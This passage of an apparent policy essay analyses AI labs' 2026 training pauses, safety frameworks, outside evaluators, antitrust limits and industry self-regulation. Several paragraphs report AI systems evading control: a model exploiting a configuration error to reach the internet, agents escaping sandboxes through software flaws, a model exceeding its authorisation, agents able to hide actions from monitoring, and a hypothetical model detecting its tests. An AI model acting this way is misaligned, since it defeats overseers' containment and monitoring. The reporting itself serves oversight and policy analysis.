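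OpenAI paused work again on September 20, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company halted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Customers could still use existing products. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position but did not say by how much, Business Standard reports.

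Before restarting on October 1, OpenAI directed teams of AI agents to try to escape its restricted environments. Some succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which they used to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

During the same pause, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra, which had begun reaching customers that month, stayed on the market. OpenAI had also said that it would not go public in 2026 while its safety efforts continued, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).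 If safety was the main reason, holding back also meant going without the money a listing would have raised, though companies postpone listings for many reasons.

### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

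Anthropic's products were not delayed in the same way. Tech Trenches reports that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 but held some newer models back from general release until it had better filters against misuse. The cost of the six weeks is hard to estimate. Anthropic owes payments for computing and infrastructure over twelve months that average about $8 billion per six weeks. That is a rough upper limit on the value of idle chips, and the real figure is probably much lower because the company can use the chips to serve customers or run other research.

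Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt.

This two-week wait sets the lab back by a little over a day if the new model would make research 10% faster than the previous model does, and by a week if it would double the speed of research. So the setback is small today and grows as self-improvement gets stronger, but it can never exceed 14 days per model.

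### What rivals did in the meantime

There is no clear case of a lab slowing down because a rival had. Anthropic's summer pause came soon after OpenAI's, but Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with. The Business Times describes the November delay as echoing those at OpenAI, but this comparison isn't evidence that OpenAI's delays caused it.

Rival labs kept launching models during the pauses. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September halt began. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, on September 30, the day before the halt ended, according to 9to5Google. Labs prepare launches well in advance, so the dates don't show that either lab took advantage of the pause, only that neither delayed its launch because of it. Google regained the top of the model rankings in the following weeks, while Anthropic was delaying its pretraining run.

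Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the September call for a slowdown. He argued that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because customers will not buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Chinese state media attributed the call to fear of Chinese competition. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that China Daily compared the proposed agreement to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

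OpenAI responded most warmly, but it did not match Anthropic's delay. Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators, and on November 30 he and Brockman published their own essay calling for limits on superintelligence. They asked for common standards so that companies that spend longer on testing do not lose out to faster competitors. But they set no numerical threshold or timetable, and they did not make OpenAI's pace depend on Anthropic's.

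### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that lab A leads, B is two months behind it, C is three months behind and D is five. If A pauses and nobody else changes pace, A's next advance arrives either when A resumes and finishes it or when B catches up, whichever is sooner:

delay to the frontier = the shorter of A's pause and A's lead

The same reasoning covers pauses by several labs, except that the lead to count is the one over the first lab that keeps working.

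| Who pauses | Length of pause | Greatest delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| A | six weeks | six weeks |
| A | six months | two months |
| B | six months | none |
| A and B | six months | three months |
| A, B and C | six months | five months |

These are maximums because a lab may make up lost time later, for example by shortening another stage of training. A lab can also use its lead only once. After a six-week pause, A is less than three weeks ahead of B, so a second pause of the same length would delay the frontier by less than three weeks.

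Applying this to 2026 requires knowing who was ahead, which is hard because rankings mainly cover released models. Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic took the lead in September with Opus 5.5. If it still led in November, its delay could have held back the frontier by up to six weeks, but if Google's return to the top of the rankings reflected a real lead in development, the delay didn't hold back the frontier at all. OpenAI halted training twice, for a total of 25 days, and this also delayed the frontier only to the extent that OpenAI was ahead.

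Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the American labs are so close together. That is a fair description of what Anthropic gave up, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But such a narrow gap also limits how long Anthropic can delay everyone else.

### What the arithmetic omits

A short delay can still reduce risk if the lab uses it well. OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days, but it exposed escape routes that the company had not known about. One was a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool built into widely used web software, that could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers issued updated versions after OpenAI told them about the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Everyone who installs the update is safer, even if rival labs don't slow down.

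The assumption that followers keep a constant speed is also doubtful. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and less capable models to distil (train their own models on the answers of). Anthropic's six-week delay to prevent theft could hold some rivals back for much longer than six weeks, because a developer that stole a frontier model's weights would catch up at once. But a rival that sees the leader stop may invest more because it thinks it has a chance to win.

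A lab that gives up revenue or part of its lead by pausing also gives governments and rivals a reason to think it believes its own warnings about AI. The hold on Mythos is the strongest such evidence from 2026 if Amodei's account of the cost is right. The November delay is weaker evidence because investors evidently did not treat six weeks as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, by about 7% in the morning according to Tech Trenches and by more than 10% at one point according to The Business Times. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the announcement.

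It is unclear how long a lab could sustain a pause. One LessWrong commenter on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* imagines a lab that discovers its newest model has dangerous goals. Three weeks later, 40% of the staff are working on the problem. They have tried several fixes but cannot tell whether any has worked, because the model can recognise when researchers are testing it. The lab's lead is down to one month, and people are eager to release one of the doubtful versions. The scenario is invented, but a real lab that paused over its model's goals might also have no clear test for when to resume. OpenAI could restart after 11 days partly because a security flaw has a recognisable repair.

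### Whether outsiders can check a pause

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training run. Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start the run, and it makes the same objection to the 14-day wait. Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research, and Amodei does not say that anyone will log which jobs use the new model or publish the log.

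Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in its October prospectus. It listed among the risks to its business that it had "recently" put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to guard against theft of its weights. The critic objects that the company presented the same fact as a risk before the stock market listing and as leadership after it. That is a reasonable complaint about publicity, but it does not cast doubt on the delay itself, and "more than a month" is consistent with six weeks.

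In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and suggested that an outside evaluator could judge which research the 14-day rule covers. Anthropic had already let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, work inside the company from August 12 to October 29. METR concluded that AI was speeding up the company's progress, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An evaluator with that kind of access could confirm when a training run started, but nobody has published such a confirmation for the November delay.

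OpenAI has also let outsiders review its internal systems. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that a pilot review had found several weaknesses, including one that would have allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

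### Why the labs cannot simply agree to pause together

A pause by three labs gains more time than a pause by one, but an agreement to take it could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Each lab may slow its own models, but *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that when competitors agree to slow down together, a court could treat the arrangement as a deal to restrict output or innovation.

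Lawyers disagree about how such a case would end. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the labs had made their position harder to defend by talking about slowing down, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output and only then at its purpose. He thinks they should have proposed shared safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and competition. He thinks it is protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows competitors to accept a restriction that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs.

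The European Commission fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion after their cooperation on technology to reduce emissions, which was good in itself, turned into an agreement not to do better than the law required. The carmakers agreed to withhold a public benefit, whereas the labs say they want to prevent a harm. But the case shows that regulators will punish agreements about the pace of technical improvement as well as agreements about price.

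On September 18, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal pact on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite the employees' July statement as a sign of earlier coordination. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They would have to persuade the court that public statements of support amounted to an agreement, but the suit gives lab leaders a reason to be careful about endorsing each other's proposals.

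Much other cooperation is probably lawful. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from October, distinguishes topics that competitors can discuss fairly safely from those where discussion comes close to breaking antitrust law.

| Lower legal risk | Higher legal risk |
|---|---|
| Reports of incidents and malicious use | Timing of releases |
| Weaknesses in models and defences against attack | Investment in training |
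| Joint safety testing | Planned capabilities and the pace of development |

The first column resembles the exchange of cybersecurity information, which American regulators said in a 2014 policy statement was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The labs already do some of this. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lehane may well be right about sharing information, but that would not make it lawful for the three companies to agree on a common speed of development.

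Officials have offered the labs meetings and possible guidance but have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that asking for regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. On September 17 he said that he was considering an update to the cybersecurity guidance and would meet any lab that asked, but that none had, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October 7, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

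No antitrust exemption is known to have followed. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether a joint slowdown would need one.

A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched these letters in July 2026 but in August withdrew one it had issued in 1987. A letter would therefore give labs some reassurance, but not a permanent guarantee. Private plaintiffs could still sue despite a letter or new guidance, although a court might find the government's view persuasive. A law that set the same pace for every lab would largely avoid these legal risks, because the companies would be obeying a public rule instead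 of making a private agreement.

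## Safety policies, shared standards and outside inspectors

A pause uses up a lab's lead, but a safety practice can spread to rivals and stay in use. The practice that has spread furthest is the safety framework, a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and California had passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish theirs. If Anthropic's policy caused all this, a single lab can have a lot of influence while giving up little, but the labs may all have been responding to the same pressure, in which case Anthropic changed much less.

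### How the first framework spread

Anthropic modelled its policy on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and attached safeguards to each. Anthropic would test its models as they improved, and the company would stop if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. It rewrote the policy in October 2024 but kept its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

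The idea came partly from METR, which introduced the concept in 2023, according to the March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The forum post *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible commitments* reports that Anthropic had already announced in March 2023 that it planned to make public commitments of this kind and let an outside organisation evaluate its models. Anthropic's clearest contribution was to be the first to adopt such a policy, which METR could not do because it builds no frontier models.

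OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The two later labs may have copied Anthropic, but the British government had also asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and METR was advising developers on how to write them. OpenAI announced in October that it was working on one. Anthropic probably influenced the form of OpenAI's framework and may have sped it up by some months, but OpenAI might well have written one anyway.

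The later figures point more strongly to outside pressure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. In its 2024 edition, METR counted three companies that had detailed policies before Seoul. There were twelve by March 2025, and METR still counted twelve in its December 2025 edition. If recruits and customers had been driving the spread, more companies would probably have adopted policies after the deadline.

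Four more companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, so eight of the twenty signatories had not done what they promised. Six of them, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, had published no safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of another kind. But nearly all the leading American labs already had a framework by March 2025, so any copying after that would have shown up as better policies, which this count does not measure.

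California and New York then required frameworks by law, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. The labs' influence is easier to see here, because legislators could require something the main companies already did, which made it hard for those companies to call the requirement unworkable. But the voluntary document and the legal one can differ. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that a lab will write one submission for the law and another "for real" if it has to.

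### The race to the top and its critics

Amodei credits the race to the top with spreading such practices. Some recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he writes, and he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, by his account, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed risk reports help the public judge the whole industry.

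The recruits' explanations may not be reliable. Mowshowitz suggests that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices to fit in, so rivals may overestimate how much other candidates care. That could still lead rivals to copy the practice, and he thinks the effects are usually good. A more serious problem is that recruits can see whether a lab has published a policy but not how well it follows it, so rivals have more reason to publish a similar policy than to do the work it requires.

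In the earlier example of five labs, the total risk fell from 36% to 24% when two rivals fully copied the careful lab. If they copy only its paperwork, and each rival's risk falls from 10% to 9%, the total falls only to 34%.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond written policies and published the results of tests they had run on each other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models were at least as well aligned as its own, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models respected the hierarchy of instructions well but were less good at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards. A rival has the skill to find such faults and good reason to look for them. But both labs chose what to make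 available for testing, and the tests did not cover GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

The main objection, which Amodei partly accepts, is that the leading lab also speeds up the race. In the five-lab example, suppose two rivals copy the careful lab, but the faster pace leaves everyone less time for safety work. If the risk rises from 2% to 4% at each of the three careful labs and from 10% to 14% at each of the other two, the total risk is 35%, almost as high as if no rival had copied anything.

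Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured either effect. But Amodei also writes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a lab that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that if a lab can improve its rivals' practices from second place, it has less excuse for pushing the frontier forward. Amodei would need to show that the extra influence a lab gains by being first outweighs the effect of speeding up development, and he has offered only his general judgement that Anthropic's record supports the strategy.

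### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks from its models.

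Under the old policy, the decision to stop depended on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, but now it also depends on how close its rivals are. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic, which had started the practice of adopting these policies, thus moved towards OpenAI's weaker position on their most demanding commitment, the commitment to stop.

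The change is defensible, since a company that stops alone gives up a lot and gains little time when rivals are close behind. A promise that a company is likely to break in an emergency may also be worse than no promise, because governments might rely on it. Anthropic still held back Mythos and delayed a training run after it dropped the pledge.

The change did remove a standard that outsiders could use to judge that restraint. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, four issued after version 3.0. Updating a policy as researchers learn more is sensible, but Anthropic can also change any term that becomes inconvenient.

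### How a voluntary standard gains force

Customers can make a voluntary standard harder for a lab to abandon. A bank or government department, for example, can write the lab's safety framework into its contract. If the lab dropped a safeguard, it would lose the customer or face a claim for breach. This works better for practices that protect the customer, such as keeping data secure, than for those that mainly protect everyone else.

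Insurers can charge more to a lab that fails an inspection, or refuse to cover it. But they need a way to estimate the risk, and there are no past claims for a catastrophe that has never happened. A large enough catastrophe would also cost more than any insurer could pay, so premiums alone could not make a lab fully account for the worst outcomes.

Courts can hold companies to a standard they never adopted. American negligence law requires a company to take reasonable care, and judges consider what others in the industry do, but they don't have to accept common practice as good enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios for weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios. By the same reasoning, if one lab shows that a precaution is practical, its rivals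 will find it harder to defend going without it.

Legislators could strengthen or weaken this pressure. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies licensed by the government should certify labs that volunteer for oversight. Several certifiers would compete on cost and methods. A certified lab would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This protection gives labs a strong reason to join, but if a certifier turned out to be lax, victims would be unable to bring the lawsuits that might have exposed it. Amodei, by contrast, thinks that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability.

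Competition among certifiers also lets labs look for the most lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would have developers hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would create a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to labs, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If someone else assigns the evaluator, it can write a harsh report without losing its next job.

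### Hassabis's standards body and Altman's forum

In July 2026 Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. It would start with voluntary reviews of models before release. These could later become a condition of selling a model in the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. A comparable body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government regulator.

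FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is a serious penalty because American law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to belong. Hassabis's body would lack that power while its reviews were voluntary. A lab that disliked a finding could release the model anyway, and the body would depend on fees from the labs it was criticising. At that stage, it would mainly be useful for agreeing on tests and training inspectors so that a later law could take effect quickly.

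A standards body could also help with the antitrust problem. Ball thinks labs need a third-party intermediary to share safety research, and a standards body could collect incident reports from every lab and pass on the lessons without revealing any lab's release plans.

Altman proposed a forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The forum, led by the United States, would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and to markets. That threat would have less force against China, which has its own models, than against countries that depend on American ones. The arrangement would also give the certifying countries a good deal of control over everyone else's access to AI.

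Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block dangerous models from the start, like the regulator that certifies aircraft. Even so, rivals welcomed Hassabis's plan. Altman called it "thoughtful" and Musk "a good starting point", according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". The plan was easy to praise because it did not yet require anything of them. The labs' agreement also revives concern about regulatory capture, since start-ups lack the lawyers and security teams to pass a demanding certification process. But all three plans cover only the most powerful models, which few start-ups can afford to build.

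### Evaluators inside the labs

Most outside testing used to happen shortly before a release, through the same kind of interface that customers use. Such tests reveal little about how a lab trains a model or uses it internally. At one point, METR had tried out some evaluations with Anthropic and OpenAI but had no formal agreement for access, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised to give outside inspectors, called embedded evaluators, ongoing access like that of employees. They would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, though those supervisors answer to a public authority and have a legal right to be there. Altman promised the same access on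 the same day.

The evaluators quickly set out what they thought the promise required. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked for full editorial control and for several evaluators at each lab. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, called for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns in its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on decisions.

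Negotiations with evaluators were harder than the labs' promises had suggested. As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. The labs feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. One idea was to have lab employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

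The agreements that followed vary a great deal.

| Lab | Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff inside; no approval needed to publish |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty | Model evaluations and adversarial tests | Still at an early stage in October |
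| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

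METR's arrangement at Anthropic came closest to the original promise. METR's staff had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, and METR could publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covered. That right matters because Anthropic later redacted much of METR's best evidence.

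OpenAI signed its four agreements on November 16. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's researchers may speak only to authorised employees OpenAI selects, and only about agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but it agreed not to do so merely because a finding was unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose a refusal by OpenAI.

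These investigations are useful, but they are not what Altman promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that the pilots are short, that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had asked for a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalls asking colleagues why the company was haggling over small improvements in access after Altman had promised so much. He and the other two, who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report, consider the agreements a retreat from the pledge.

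This is the best recent test of the race to the top, and the result is mixed. Altman copied the promise within a day, but OpenAI took two months to act on it and then offered less. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary statement that lab leaders and President Trump signed in September. The Hugging Face incident had also put pressure on OpenAI. Anthropic's example probably had some effect, but that effect is hard to separate from these other causes.

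Money is another possible source of bias. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. Most of its money comes from foundations and other donors, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it uses large amounts of free access to the labs' models. Faculty belongs to Accenture, a consulting company that announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. This partnership seems to conflict with the forum's condition that evaluators should have no other significant business with a lab. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

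Even an evaluator that takes no money from the labs depends on them for access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, a planned two-day visit became three visits totaling six days. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps. The researchers stood by their conclusions and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that, while writing and redacting the report, they had considered that it might discourage labs from inviting evaluators in after future incidents. Giving evaluators a legal right of entry would remove most of that worry.

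### Lessons from the chemical and nuclear industries

American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required every member to adopt principles and codes on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Members largely assessed their own progress, and the association did not publicly punish those that fell behind.

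Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the federal register of toxic releases to compare members' and non-members' plants from 1987 to 1996, allowing for each plant's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

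Companies chose whether to belong, so unmeasured differences between members and non-members might explain part of the result. But in 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members and reached a harsher conclusion, estimating that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. In a separate paper, they found that membership reduced accidents. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion is expensive for the company and hard to hide, whereas neighbours may never notice a gradual release of chemicals. The trade association later required members to obtain outside certification.

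Nuclear operators built a stricter system. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American company that runs a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. Teams that include experienced staff from other operators visit each plant about every two years, watch people at work and grade the plant. INPO then presents the grades to the chief executives of all the companies at a private meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing.

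American reactors have since become much more reliable. They produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government also tightened its own rules after the accident. INPO's inspections also failed to prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

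Three outside pressures gave INPO's grades more force than Responsible Care's codes. The operators' mutual insurer considered the grades when setting premiums. Federal law required every operator to help pay if damages from an accident at any plant exceeded that plant's own insurance, so each company had a direct interest in how carefully the others worked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also close a plant.

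The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) recounts that INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. The regulator ordered the plant to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top two executives soon left.

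Unlike early Responsible Care, the AI labs' arrangements have the advantage of outside evaluators. But these evaluators have no insurer or regulator to act on a bad report, so publishing it is almost their only means of pressure. INPO can keep its reports from the public because others act on them. It also gets access more easily. In its early decades, most electricity companies served separate regions and lost little by letting another company's engineer see how they ran a plant. A lab that did the same could lose its lead, which helps explain why trade secrets have caused so much trouble in the evaluators' negotiations.

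## American state laws and the money spent on them

Only legislators could give evaluators a legal right of entry, and labs have both supported and opposed frontier AI bills in American state legislatures. Political scientists have studied what companies in other industries gain from such efforts, and money matters less predictably than most people assume.

### Business influence on rules in general

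The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One reason, which Mancur Olson had given in 1965, is that a rule can cost a few companies a great deal, so they organise to fight it, while each member of the public gains too little from it to organise in support. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on both to argue that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench its largest companies. He would rely instead on older, more general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence.

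In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues found that the side with more money did not win much more often than its opponents, partly because most sides were coalitions of rich and poor groups. They asked a sample of Washington lobbyists what they were working on and followed the resulting 98 issues over four years. Policy did not change at all on about 60% of them, but when it did change, the change was often large.

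They argue that existing policy already reflects earlier fights, so whoever won those fights only has to defend the result. AI had almost no rules, so labs that wanted to be left alone started with an advantage over labs that wanted a law. However, the study covers only issues that lobbyists were already working on, so it misses cases where an industry is so strong that nobody bothers to propose a rule.

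*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, found a clearer advantage for business. Before making a rule, a federal agency publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone and must consider them. The Yackees compared the drafts and final versions of 40 rules on labour and transport with about 1,700 comments. Businesses sent more than half of the comments. Agencies tended to move the final rule in the direction businesses wanted, and more so when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. But few members of the public had heard of these rules, and a company probably has more influence when few other people are paying attention.

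The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has pointed out that a rule that suits an industry does not prove capture, since officials may have wanted it anyway. A legislator who expects a fight may also drop a provision before anyone objects to it, which leaves no trace in the record. Lobbyists also claim credit for votes they did not change, which makes the evidence even less reliable.

### How companies reach AI policymakers

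For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies might capture policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence through academic research, and nine mentioned control over the information officials receive. The experts worried about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that favours some goals at the expense of others.

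These counts record what a small, hand-picked group believed, so they are weak evidence of how often each method works. They can still help researchers decide what to study, because if agenda-setting matters most, a study of votes and amendments will miss much of a lab's influence.

The fourth channel, information, is the easiest to check, at least in part. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites. The researchers had expected the opposite, that companies might overwhelm officials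 with technical evidence.

Trade associations, which usually speak for industry, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make their case informally and leave the legal arguments to their associations. That would make their finding less reassuring. They also counted citations without testing whether any comment changed a rule, and many of the 40 proposals they studied were only requests for information. A lab that can call a governor's staff has little need to rely on legal citations in a comment.

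### SB 1047, from draft to veto

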